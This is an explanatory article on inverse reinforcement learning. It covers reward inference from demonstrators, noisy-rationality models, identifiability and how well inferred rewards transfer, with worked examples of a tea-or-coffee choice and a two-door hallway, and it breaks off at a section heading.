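# How reliable is a reward function inferred from trusted but imperfect demonstrators?

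## How is a reward function inferred from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour. A program observes a demonstrator and searches for a reward function, a rule that assigns higher numbers to better situations, that makes sense of the demonstrator's behaviour. Engineers want such a rule because a machine can use it to pursue the same goal in situations where nobody has shown it what to do. Driving is a common example. Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that they could drive competently but could not confidently specify how much a safe following distance should count against speed, lane position and other factors.

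Inferring a reward function from behaviour is most attractive when the demonstrator has aims that a machine ought to adopt. Such people, whom we can call exemplars, still misjudge odds, believe false things and plan badly. To infer their goals from their behaviour, we have to assume something about how these failings affect their actions.

### A decision problem in an office kitchen

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and computes good behaviour from it. Its usual setting is the Markov decision process, and a small example can include all the parts of one.

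An office worker is in the kitchen and wants a hot drink. Her *state* is the situation she is in: empty-handed in the kitchen, waiting for the kettle, holding coffee, or holding tea. When she is empty-handed, she has two *actions*, pressing the button on the coffee machine or filling the kettle. The *dynamics* are the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next. The machine delivers coffee on four presses out of five and otherwise does nothing, and she can then press again. The kettle never fails, but tea takes two steps, while coffee takes one if the press succeeds. The *reward function* gives, say, 1 for reaching either drink and 0 for everything else. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

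Waiting has a cost, which a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 expresses: a reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γ to the power t of its face value. A *policy* is a rule saying which action she takes in each state, or with what probability. The *value* of a policy from some state is the expected sum of discounted rewards,

V = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …].

With γ at 0.9, tea is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to her. Pressing the coffee button until it works is worth V = 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × V), or about 0.88. So her best policy is coffee, although she likes the two drinks equally. People's choices depend on the dynamics as well as on what they want, so inferring a reward takes more than counting choices.

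The *action value* Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on.

### Running the problem backwards

In 1964, the control theorist Rudolf Kalman posed an early version of the inverse problem for simple linear systems. He asked how to find every performance measure for which a given control rule is optimal. Economists had by then been inferring preferences from purchases for decades, an approach called revealed preference. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) brought the question into machine learning. The task was to find the reward function that an agent is optimising, given a model of its environment and measurements of its sensory inputs and its behaviour in various circumstances.

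Two years later came the first algorithms. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the demonstrator acts optimally and worked out which rewards fit that assumption. Number the actions so that the demonstrator takes action 1 in every state. Let P₁ be the table of next-state probabilities under action 1, and Pₐ the same table for some other action a. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introductory article, gives their condition on R, the list of state rewards:

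(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

The factor (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the value of each state to someone who keeps acting as the demonstrator does. The condition therefore means that, from every state, the demonstrator's action leads on average to next states at least as valuable as those any other action would reach. A worker who always presses the coffee button meets this condition even if she likes tea slightly better, as long as coffee's reward is at least about 92% of tea's.

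A reward of zero everywhere also meets this condition, as do infinitely many others. Ng and Russell chose among them using two rules of thumb. They preferred rewards that make the demonstrated action beat the next best by the widest margin, within a fixed bound, and rewards that are small and concentrated in few states. Both preferences fit into a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. But neither is evidence about the demonstrator. In the kitchen example, the margin rule alone sets coffee's reward as high and tea's as low as the bounds allow, although nothing the worker did suggests that she dislikes tea.

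*Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) made the margin idea practical for robots that plan routes across open country. The reward is a weighted sum of map features such as slope and vegetation. The demonstrated route must have a higher reward than every other route, by a margin that grows with how much the other route differs from it. The computation starts with all weights at zero. It finds the best route under the current weights plus a bonus for leaving the demonstrated path, shifts the weights towards features that are more common on the demonstrated route, and repeats. Slack terms let a demonstration violate the margin for a penalty, so that one odd route does not ruin the fit. In one test, the researchers gave example routes in one region of a map, first a set that kept to the road and then a set that seemed to favour stealth. In each case, the learned weights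 produced the same kind of route in a separate region.

Abbeel and Ng had already shown that a learner can do as well as the demonstrator without finding the true reward. They too assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w lists their weights. They defined a policy's *feature expectations* μ as the expected discounted total of each feature under that policy. Their algorithm, known as feature matching, runs as follows.

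1. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance ε.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

When the algorithm ends, some random mixture of the collected policies has feature expectations within ε of the demonstrator's. A policy's value is w·μ, so if the weights are bounded, two policies with nearly equal feature expectations earn nearly equal reward whatever the true weights are. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the number of states and grows roughly as k log k, where k is the number of features.

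Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a simulated motorway. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" style that avoided collisions and a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. In all five, the learned policy resembled the demonstration. In the nasty style, the demonstrator was in collision about 12% of the time and the learned driver about 13%, and the learned weight on collisions was strongly positive. In another style, the demonstrator kept to the middle lane and ignored other cars, yet the learned weight on collisions was still very slightly positive. This fits Abbeel and Ng's warning that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

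Feature matching can reproduce an imperfect demonstrator's mistakes. If kerb strikes are among the features and the demonstrator clips the kerb once a mile, a policy that matches the features will also clip it about once a mile.

### Allowing for mistakes

The Gradient notes that Ng and Russell listed suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for later work. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) explained how it causes problems for two existing approaches. Margin methods do badly when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives, which happens often when the demonstrator errs. With feature matching, many mixtures of policies reproduce an imperfect demonstrator's average feature values, and the method has no principle for picking one.

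Ziebart and colleagues picked the distribution over paths with the greatest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread one that still matches the demonstrator's average features. When every action has a certain outcome, this distribution has a simple form. Writing exp(x) for e to the power x,

P(path) = exp(reward of the path) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the same expression over all paths, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as probable. To fit the weights, the program computes how much of each feature the current model expects, subtracts that from the demonstrator's average, and moves the weights in the direction of the difference. When the difference reaches zero, the features match.

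The test data came from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whom the researchers tracked by GPS for twelve weeks and more than 100,000 miles. On trips held back from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 75.3% for maximum margin planning and 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route. This modest gain is limited evidence about learning from faulty demonstrators, for two reasons. First, the researchers had thrown out roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, so the test excluded some of the messiest driving. Second, the test measured how well the model predicted routes, so if all 25 drivers shared a bad habit, the model would have scored higher by encoding it in the weights as a preference.

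The 2008 method relied on an approximation when the dynamics were random. A later variant, maximum causal entropy, handles random dynamics properly by letting each choice depend only on what has happened so far. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

One can also place the randomness in each single action instead of the whole path. Researchers call this noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann:

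P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in state s. The *rationality parameter* β sets how strongly the demonstrator favours better actions. At zero, choice is random. As β grows, the policy approaches certainty, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, note of the same formula in a current textbook. The formula carries a definite claim about human error, namely that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones.

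An assumption of this kind, which links a demonstrator's reward function to their behaviour, is called a *behavioural model*. Models that look similar can predict different behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes from A to B, where the first junction separates one route from the other two. The path model gives each route a probability of one third. Noisy rationality splits the probability evenly at the junction, so the lone route gets half and the other two get a quarter each. A learner that sees drivers spread evenly over all three routes would therefore infer different rewards under the two models.

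*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced Bayesian IRL, which is based on the noisy-rationality formula. The learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each candidate reward before any observation. It then computes how probable the observed actions would be under each candidate and multiplies that by the candidate's prior probability. Rescaling the results so that they add up to 1 gives the posterior.

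Suppose candidate reward A values tea at 1 and coffee at 0, and candidate reward B reverses these values. Both drinks are now ready on the counter, so the value of an action is the reward of the drink, and β is 1. Under A, the worker takes tea with probability e/(e + 1), about 73%, and coffee with probability 27%. Under B, the percentages swap. Each choice of tea therefore multiplies the odds on A by e, and each choice of coffee divides them by e. After eight teas and two coffees, a learner that started with even odds has odds of e⁶, or about 403 to 1, in favour of A. A learner that started with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of B still has odds of about 2.5 to 1 in favour of B.

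That result depends heavily on β. The same ten drinks favour A by only 1.8 to 1 when β is 0.1, but by about 66 million to 1 when β is 3.

The worker's two coffee choices are usually read as mistakes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces how economists who infer preferences from sequences of choices arrived at the same formula from a different assumption. In the economists' models, the person chooses perfectly well but acts on facts the observer cannot see, so the choices only look random from outside. The worker may have slept badly on the two coffee days, for example. Both readings give the same likelihoods, but they differ on what a helpful machine should do. It should serve tea every time if the coffees were mistakes, but that would be wrong on two days out of ten if she had reasons for choosing coffee.

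When there are more than a handful of candidate rewards, nobody can list them all, so Ramachandran and Amir's program samples them with a random walk. At each step it proposes a small change to the current reward, updates the policy if the best one has changed, and accepts or rejects the proposal according to the ratio of the two rewards' posterior probabilities. The rewards it visits form a sample from the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir also proved that the learner can minimise its expected loss over the posterior by acting optimally for the average reward. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a sampler whose steps take much less computation and which also works where states vary continuously.

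Ramachandran and Amir tested their Bayesian method on two deliberately imperfect demonstrators. The first was a program that had stopped learning before it reached the best policy, and the second planned only a limited number of steps ahead. In random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, their method came closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies lost less value. But the flaws were mild, since the first demonstrator was already reasonably close to optimal and the second looked almost as far ahead as the task required.

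### Why not simply copy?

A learner could copy the demonstrator's actions without inferring a reward function, by predicting what the demonstrator would do in each state. Engineers call this imitation learning or behavioural cloning.

A copied policy can fail when the environment changes. Suppose the coffee machine wears out and delivers on only two presses in five. For the worker who likes both drinks equally, the value of pressing drops to about 0.78, below the 0.81 of making tea. A copy of her old policy keeps pressing, but a learner that has her reward function and the new dynamics can recompute the best policy and switch to tea. The difference in value, about 0.03, is the old policy's *regret*, the true reward lost by following it instead of the best policy. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue more generally that even slight changes in the dynamics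 can leave a copied policy unusable while the reward function still applies. The recomputed policy is only as good as the inferred reward, so a learner that had settled on the margin rule's answer, coffee high and tea low, would also keep pressing.

Arora and Doshi also explain why an inferred reward should be judged by regret. Two reward functions that agree almost everywhere can still produce very different behaviour because of the few places where they differ. Counting the states in which two policies agree is a poor measure too, since one wrong action in a crucial state can ruin the task.

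Economists rely on transfer when they forecast the effects of untried laws. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, with little variation over time, so past behaviour offers hardly any direct evidence of what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe how a team of economists inferred car owners' preferences under the high tax, then computed how the same people would buy and trade cars under other rates. The model predicted that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol could raise revenue, cut emissions and leave most citizens better off. This forecast depends on preferences staying the same when the tax changes.

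A reward function can also be far more compact than a policy. Abbeel and Ng built a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided it into 64 square regions, and gave a few of the regions a reward. A full policy must specify an action for each of the 16,384 cells, whereas the reward is 64 numbers, most of them zero. Their learner performed nearly as well as the demonstrator after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the copying methods needed. The set-up favoured the learner because the demonstrator was optimal, the learner was given the dynamics, and the true reward was constant within each region.

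A machine that infers the reward might also outperform the demonstrator. If reward A is correct and the two coffees were slips, a machine that copies the demonstrator exactly serves tea eight times in ten and earns 8, while one that maximises A serves tea every time and earns 10. This is a major attraction of inferring a reward from a trusted but fallible demonstrator, but it depends on correctly distinguishing the demonstrator's slips from their aims.

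### Trusting aims and trusting actions

None of these methods needs the demonstrator to have good aims. Abbeel and Ng's program used the same steps to fit a reward for ramming cars as for avoiding them, and Ramachandran and Amir propose inferring the rewards of poker opponents. Trusting the demonstrator's aims matters when people decide how to use the inferred reward. An exemplar is a person whose true reward function is worth giving to a machine.

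Whether the inferred reward function matches the true one depends on how well the demonstrator's actions serve their aims, and on how accurately the behavioural model describes how they fall short. It is easy to confuse trust in a demonstrator's aims with trust in their actions. For example, a parent who wants only a child's health may still press the doctor for antibiotics to treat a cold, on which they have no effect. The parent's aim deserves trust, but a learner that assumes the parent is a near-optimal planner will conclude that antibiotics are part of what the parent values.

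The classical papers state fairly openly how much competence they assume. Abbeel and Ng describe a demonstrator who is "trying (without necessarily succeeding)" to maximise reward. They promise performance about equal to the demonstrator's, so a learner taught by a sincere but clumsy demonstrator will be clumsy too. Ramachandran and Amir do not assume that the demonstrator is infallible, but they do assume that mistakes are scattered and become rarer as they lose more reward. They also assume that the demonstrator's policy stays fixed, which rules out someone who is still learning the task.

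Suppose the office worker now fetches drinks for a colleague. She wants only to please him, but she wrongly believes that he prefers tea. He prefers coffee, so the reward that expresses her aim is B. She brings him tea eight times and, when the tea runs out, coffee twice. The learner again computes odds of 403 to 1 in favour of A. A machine that acts on A brings tea all ten times and never pleases the colleague, whereas she pleased him twice. Lowering β would weaken the learner's confidence in A, but eight teas and two coffees will favour the wrong reward as long as β is above zero.

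## Would a reward inferred from a perfect demonstrator carry over to a new setting?

The worker who fetched tea for her colleague misled the learner because she held a false belief. But a learner can also draw the wrong conclusion from a demonstrator who makes no mistakes.

Suppose a demonstrator stands in a hallway with two doors. The left door leads to a room with a prize worth 1, and the right door leads to an empty room. The visit ends after one step in either room. The demonstrator knows all this and goes left every time. This behaviour fits a reward for being in the room with the prize, but it also fits a reward for going through the left door, whatever lies behind it. If someone then swaps the two rooms, a learner that inferred the prize reward goes right and gets the prize, while a learner that inferred the left-door reward goes left and misses it.

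More demonstrations in the original hallway would not help distinguish the two reward functions. If the reward for going left is the right size, both functions give each door the same action value. An optimal demonstrator would then behave identically under both, and so would a noisily rational one with any β. Researchers call this a problem of *identifiability*, the degree to which the available behaviour can single out the true reward function.

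### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

The simplest ambiguity is an added constant. If the process never ends, adding the same number c to every reward changes the value of every policy by c/(1 − γ), so the ranking of policies stays the same. If the demonstrator can end the task early, a constant bonus favours prolonging it. Multiplying every reward by a positive number also leaves the best policies unchanged. Under noisy rationality, doubling the reward has the same effect on behaviour as doubling β, so a learner that does not know β cannot tell whether the demonstrator has strong preferences or chooses carefully. Neither ambiguity harms transfer, because neither changes which policy is best in a new setting.

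*Potential shaping* is more troublesome. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state. Along any path, the bonus for entering a state cancels against the charge for leaving it one step later. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, and no policy can change where it starts. So the ranking of policies stays the same.

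Suppose that in the hallway γ is 0.9, the true reward is 1 for being in the prize room, and Φ is 1 in the prize room and 0 everywhere else. The shaped reward is then 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 for going left and 1 − 1 = 0 for being in the prize room. Shaping has turned the prize reward into the left-door reward, and going left is worth 0.9 under both. If the learner's reward function can depend only on states and actions, it assigns the 0.9 to the left door, even after the swap. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) make the general point in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* that shaping preserves the best policy only if the next state in the formula is the one that the environment actually produces.

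A learner could avoid this problem by letting the reward depend on the next state as well. That creates another ambiguity, which Skalse and Abate (2024) illustrate with a slippery grid in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An agent that tries to move right ends up directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. The other directions work the same way. Behaviour on this grid depends only on the average reward of each action. A reward of 1 for each of the three rightward outcomes averages 1, but so does a reward of −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one. If leftward moves have the same rewards with the signs reversed, the demonstrator behaves the same under both reward functions. On a grid without slipping, the first function rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

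The inferred reward is also ambiguous for states the demonstrator never visits. The demonstrator in the hallway never opens the right-hand door, which shows only that the room behind it is worth no more than the prize. The room might be almost as good as the prize or terrible, and the difference matters only when the learner has to choose between that room and some third option.

Skalse and Abate proved that if the new dynamics differ from the old ones, even slightly and in a single state, two rewards can both fit the demonstrator's policy yet rank policies in essentially opposite orders in the new setting. The same holds if the dynamics stay fixed and the discount factor changes, except where actions have no effect on what happens next. These results cover the three standard behavioural models (optimal choice, noisy rationality and maximum causal entropy).

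Their example for discounting has a direct route from a start to a finish and a detour through a middle state. If the demonstrator's discount factor is 0.9, adding 90 to the reward for entering the middle state cancels out subtracting 100 from the reward for leaving it, because the penalty comes one step later and counts for only 0.9 × 100 = 90. If the learner then plans with a discount factor of 0.8, the penalty counts for only 80, and the learner overvalues the detour by 10. With larger numbers, this error can outweigh everything the demonstrator cares about.

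When nothing changes between demonstration and use, the ambiguity is much less harmful. Skalse and Abate show that any reward that fits a noisily rational demonstrator then ranks all policies correctly. A reward inferred from an optimal demonstrator is sure to have the right best policies, but it may rank the rest wrongly. In the hallway, an optimal demonstrator goes left every time whether the prize is worth 1 or 100. A noisily rational one with β at 1 goes left about 71% of the time for a prize worth 1 and practically always for a prize worth 100. If the learner knows β, it can use how often this demonstrator errs to infer how much the prize matters.

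These worst-case theorems show that a reward inferred from behaviour in one environment is not guaranteed to transfer to another, but a learner might still happen to choose a good one. Skalse and Abate note that preferring simple rewards can improve the odds if the true reward is likely to be simple. This preference would rule out elaborate shapings, but it would not help much in the hallway, where "go left" is about as simple as "get the prize".

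### Choosing one reward from those that fit

The *feasible reward set* contains every reward function consistent with the demonstrations under the stated assumptions. For an optimal demonstrator, it contains every reward under which the demonstrated action has the highest action value in each visited state. Imperfect demonstrators also have feasible sets, which depend on how far short of optimal they may fall. To act in a new setting, a learner must derive a single policy from this set.

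*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts the existing ways of doing so by how optimistic they are. Many methods take an arbitrary reward from the set and work well only if it happens to be a good one. A cautious method looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over all rewards in the set. If the prize reward and the left-door reward were the only candidates, this method would choose a door at random after the swap and get the prize half the time. The cautious policy is generally hard to compute, and the method needs a limit on the size of rewards because the worst-case regret is otherwise infinite.

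Bayesian methods instead average over possible rewards, as Ramachandran and Amir did by minimising expected loss over the posterior. A natural prior for someone who knows nothing makes all rewards between −1 and 1 equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli proved that, in some environments, this prior makes certain policies more likely than others before the learner has seen any behaviour. They replaced it with a prior that limits the values of states and the gaps between action values, rather than the rewards. With suitable limits, the new prior makes all the relevant policies equally likely in the environment where the demonstrations take place.

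They then work out the *centroid*, the average of all the feasible rewards within those limits. For an optimal demonstrator, the rescaled centroid assigns 1 to the demonstrated action in each visited state and 0 to every other action there. For a noisily rational demonstrator who visits every state, the reward of an action is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the most likely action. A learner can estimate these values by counting the demonstrator's choices, without knowing the dynamics.

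In the hallway, the centroid rewards going left, so a learner that uses it will go left after the swap and find nothing. Lazzati and Metelli saw similar behaviour in simulations on a 10-by-10 grid. One demonstrator moved right for a few steps and stopped. The test environment reversed the arrow actions, so choosing "right" moved the agent left. The policy computed from the centroid repeated the demonstrator's actions as far as it could, much like a policy designed to imitate. This is reasonable if the demonstrator liked those actions for their own sake, but not if they wanted to reach a particular cell.

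So a learner that averages equally over all the rewards that fit the demonstrations ends up nearly copying the demonstrator. But copying works poorly when the dynamics change, which was a main reason to infer a reward instead. To do better, the learner needs either an assumption about what kind of reward the demonstrator has or demonstrations from more than one environment.

### Rewards that depend only on states

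One such assumption is that the demonstrator cares only about which states occur, not which actions cause them. A learner that makes this assumption cannot infer a reward for going left, so it must infer a reward for being in the prize room. It therefore goes right after the swap.

*Adversarial IRL*, a widely used method, makes this assumption. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced it. The program trains a policy and a classifier against each other. The classifier learns to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from the policy's steps, and the policy learns to take steps that the classifier attributes to the demonstrator. Both continue until the classifier can no longer find a difference. The classifier estimates the probability that a step came from the demonstrator as

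D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where π(a | s) is the policy's own probability of taking that action. The second part of f has exactly the form of potential shaping. The idea is that h absorbs the shaping, which leaves g as a clean reward function to take elsewhere.

A theorem in the 2017 paper supports this. It assumes that the true and learned rewards both depend only on the state, and that the learned reward produces the optimal policy in the original environment. It also assumes that the dynamics are *decomposable*, meaning that chains of links connect all states, where two states are linked if both can come directly after some common state. The learned reward then equals the true one up to a constant, and its best policy is also optimal for the true reward under any dynamics. Conversely, a companion theorem shows that a reward that transfers to all dynamics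 must depend only on the state.

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies gaps in this result, presenting cases that satisfy the decomposability condition but in which the method still cannot recover a transferable reward. The problem also affects *f-IRL* (2020), a related method that matches how often the demonstrator visits each state, because its proof of transfer relies on the same theorem.

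*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) proposes a replacement condition, rank(P − I) = |S| − 1, where P is the matrix of probabilities of moving between states under the optimal policy and |S| is the number of states. The condition holds when the environment has only one region that an agent can enter and never leave, which may be the whole environment. It would fail in a hallway leading to two rooms if each room's door locked permanently behind the agent. The derivation lets the discount factor approach 1, so it applies to demonstrators who hardly discount the future.

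Zhang and colleagues also argue that the condition nearly always holds in large environments. They draw the entries of P at random and show that, as the number of states grows, the condition holds with probability close to 1. They conclude that poor transfer in practice comes from unstable training, and report much better transfer after changing the training algorithms. But in a table drawn this way, every state can lead to every other in one step, whereas each place in a building or road network leads only to its neighbours. They extend the analysis to cases where the learner knows some of the structure, such as the locations of obstacles, but their main argument provides little evidence about environments with many dead ends.

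*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the requirements more strictly. Besides state-only rewards and suitably connected states, its version of the theorem requires deterministic dynamics and training that reaches the exact optimum. If the dynamics are stochastic, the actions must also have sufficiently varied effects. If the true reward depends on actions, adversarial IRL, like other methods, can determine it only up to shaping.

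People often care about actions. Someone may avoid a door because it is heavy, or refuse to lie to get a prize. Redefining the state to include what the person has just done brings the ambiguity back, because "has just gone left" then counts as a state.

Luo and colleagues also consider state-only rewards too strict an assumption. They identify another reason why adversarial rewards transfer badly, unrelated to shaping. Late in training, the classifier sees mostly policies that are nearly as good as the demonstrator, and it may lose its ability to recognise bad ones. A new policy trained from scratch can then receive misleading rewards. Their method averages over classifiers saved during training, and it compresses states and actions into a code that contains as little information as possible about the next state. In four simulated robot tasks with changed dynamics, policies trained on the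 resulting rewards scored higher than those trained with earlier adversarial methods.

### Demonstrations under different dynamics

One can watch the demonstrator in more than one environment instead of restricting the reward. If the demonstrator goes left in the original hallway but goes right in the swapped one, a reward for going left can't explain both choices.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call an inferred reward *ε-transferable* to a set of dynamics if, under every one of them, the best policy for the inferred reward has a regret of at most ε under the true reward. Their demonstrators maximize the true reward plus a bonus for random choices, as in maximum causal entropy, so they take each action at least some of the time. Demonstrations from one environment are therefore enough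 to determine the reward up to potential shaping, which leaves one free number per state.

Earlier researchers had worked out when two environments are enough for a learner that knows the demonstrator's exact policy in both. Each environment has its own family of possible shapings. Constants belong to both families, and the true reward is known up to a constant if the families have nothing else in common. In symbols, the condition is

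rank [E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] = 2|S| − 1,

where P⁰ and P¹ are the two tables of dynamics and E is a table that assigns each state's number to all the actions available there.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the condition is too weak when the learner sees only a limited number of demonstrations, as any real learner does. Their counterexample has two states and two actions, and the demonstrator wants to be in state 1. Actions have no effect on the next state in the first environment, and in the second, one action in one state has a tiny effect. The condition holds however tiny that effect is. But a demonstrator with almost no control behaves almost randomly whatever they want, so the exact opposite of the true reward explains the behaviour nearly as well. A learner that inferred this opposite reward would do badly in an environment where actions matter.

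They therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different two environments are. They treat the two families of shapings as flat surfaces in the space of all rewards and measure the angles between them. The smallest angle is always zero, because both surfaces contain the constants. If the next smallest is large enough, a reward under which both demonstrators are nearly optimal will transfer to any dynamics. They also prove that a reward inferred in a single environment will transfer to a new one if the largest angle between the two environments' surfaces is small enough.

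This last result is compatible with Skalse and Abate's finding that the slightest change in dynamics removes all guarantees, because the set-ups differ. Skalse and Abate measure how differently two rewards rank policies and ignore the size of the rewards, so a preference that is tiny next to a large shaping term can count as completely reversed. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the size of rewards and measure how much reward the learner loses. The second measure is usually the relevant one for someone who wants to use an inferred reward in a slightly different environment.

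*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, with a guarantee, for choosing which environments to collect demonstrations in. It suits cases where the environment is easy to change but the demonstrator's time is scarce. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change the weight of an object or the friction of a surface. For the method to apply, the reward must be a weighted sum of known features, and the learner must know how random the demonstrator's choices are.

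1. In the warm-up phase, ask for demonstrations in each available environment in turn, and estimate the weights.
2. In the active phase, use the current estimate to work out how strongly the best policy in each environment would respond to changes in each part of the reward.
3. Ask for a demonstration in the environment that would reveal most about the parts that earlier demonstrations have left uncertain.
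4. Update the estimate and return to step 2.

The largest regret across the available environments falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds. The number of environments affects the length of the warm-up but not this rate. Visiting the environments in turn throughout has a weaker guarantee, because the learner keeps returning to environments where it has nothing more to learn.

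Villin and colleagues tested the method on small random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner could use 10 training environments and saw 100 demonstrations in total. In some training sets, all the environments differed from each other to a similar degree, while in others some were much more distinctive than the rest. They then measured each learner's largest regret over 1,000 environments it had not seen.

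| Method | Largest regret (× 100), evenly varied training set | Largest regret (× 100), unevenly varied training set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Taking turns | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying in one fixed environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In the evenly varied sets, most of the benefit came from using several environments, and actively choosing among them added little. Active choice made a clear difference in the unevenly varied sets. When all the demonstrations came from a single environment, copying the demonstrator did better than inferring a reward (last two rows).

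In another test, the learner could choose among 100 small mazes with three possible goals. Active choice did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking turns did with 100. The claim that the method needs up to five times fewer demonstrations comes from this result, but the version that achieved it skipped the warm-up that the guarantee requires. The two-phase version caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The algorithm often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. These were useful because the demonstrator wandered evenly, which showed that no reachable cell was better than another.

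The simulated demonstrators in these tests matched the learner's assumptions exactly. The theory doesn't cover a demonstrator who always takes the best action, because the learner infers how strong preferences are from the randomness in the demonstrator's choices. Villin and colleagues suggest treating such a demonstrator as very slightly random, which loosens the guarantees.

An appendix extends the theory to demonstrators who are slightly mistaken about the objective, or whose choices are more or less random than the learner assumes. The guarantee still holds, but with an extra error proportional to the demonstrator's own regret, and more demonstrations do not remove this error. When the learner misjudges the randomness, the bound on this regret grows with the square of the relative mistake, so small mistakes add little error.

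The appendix assumes, however, that a single reward close to the true one explains the demonstrator's behaviour in every environment. Many ordinary errors break this assumption. A demonstrator who has not heard that someone swapped the rooms will go left in both hallways. A reward for going left best explains this behaviour, but it is not close to the true reward. The second environment therefore makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

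### Features that never appeared or never came apart

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ask whether a reward learned from one car in one city could help train another car in another city. This involves two kinds of change. The new car may be heavier and take longer to brake, which changes the dynamics but may not change what matters to the driver. The new city may have trams, which the first driver never had to deal with. Most theorems about transfer concern the first kind of change, where the dynamics differ.

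In a version of the hallway example, the prize is always behind a red door and the empty room behind a blue one. The reward is a weight for entering by the red door plus a weight for having the prize. Every demonstration involves both features or neither, so behaviour can reveal at most the sum of the two weights. If the sum is 1, the prize may have a weight of 1 and the red door 0, or the prize 0 and the red door 1. The red door could even have a weight of 3 and the prize −2, which would make the prize something to avoid. If the prize is behind the blue door in a new building, the blue door is the better choice under the first pair of weights, and the red door is better under the other two. A learner that prefers small weights would split the sum evenly and be indifferent between the doors.

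Swapping the left and right sides does not help if the red door moves with the prize. Restricting the reward to states does not help either, because the door's colour and the prize's presence can both be part of the state. Varied environments help here only if some of them separate the two features.

A similar problem arises when a feature never appeared in the demonstrations. Suppose a dog is asleep in the new hallway, and no dog was present during the demonstrations. The weight on stepping on dogs never affected the demonstrator's behaviour, so it can't be inferred from the data. A program that starts all weights at zero and adjusts them only to fit the data will leave this one at zero, which amounts to assuming that the demonstrator does not mind stepping on dogs. Inverse reward design instead treats such weights as unknown.

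Villin and colleagues show the effect of such gaps in a theorem that bounds regret in environments outside the available set. The bound has two terms. The first shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The second comes from parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveals, and it stays the same however many demonstrations the learner sees. It is larger when the best policy in the new environment depends heavily on those parts of the reward, and it grows with the square of the largest weights the learner considers possible. Choosing cleverly among the available environments reduces only the first term. To reduce the second, someone has to add an environment that reveals the missing parts of the reward, such as one with a dog in it or one where the prize is behind the blue door.

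## What do random and systematic mistakes do to the inferred reward?

Most theorems about transfer assume a demonstrator who makes no mistakes, or who makes exactly the kind that the learner's model accounts for. Real people also misjudge odds, overlook things and put off unpleasant work. A learner can average over random errors, but it will treat systematic errors as preferences if its model doesn't account for them.

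### Random error and the rationality parameter

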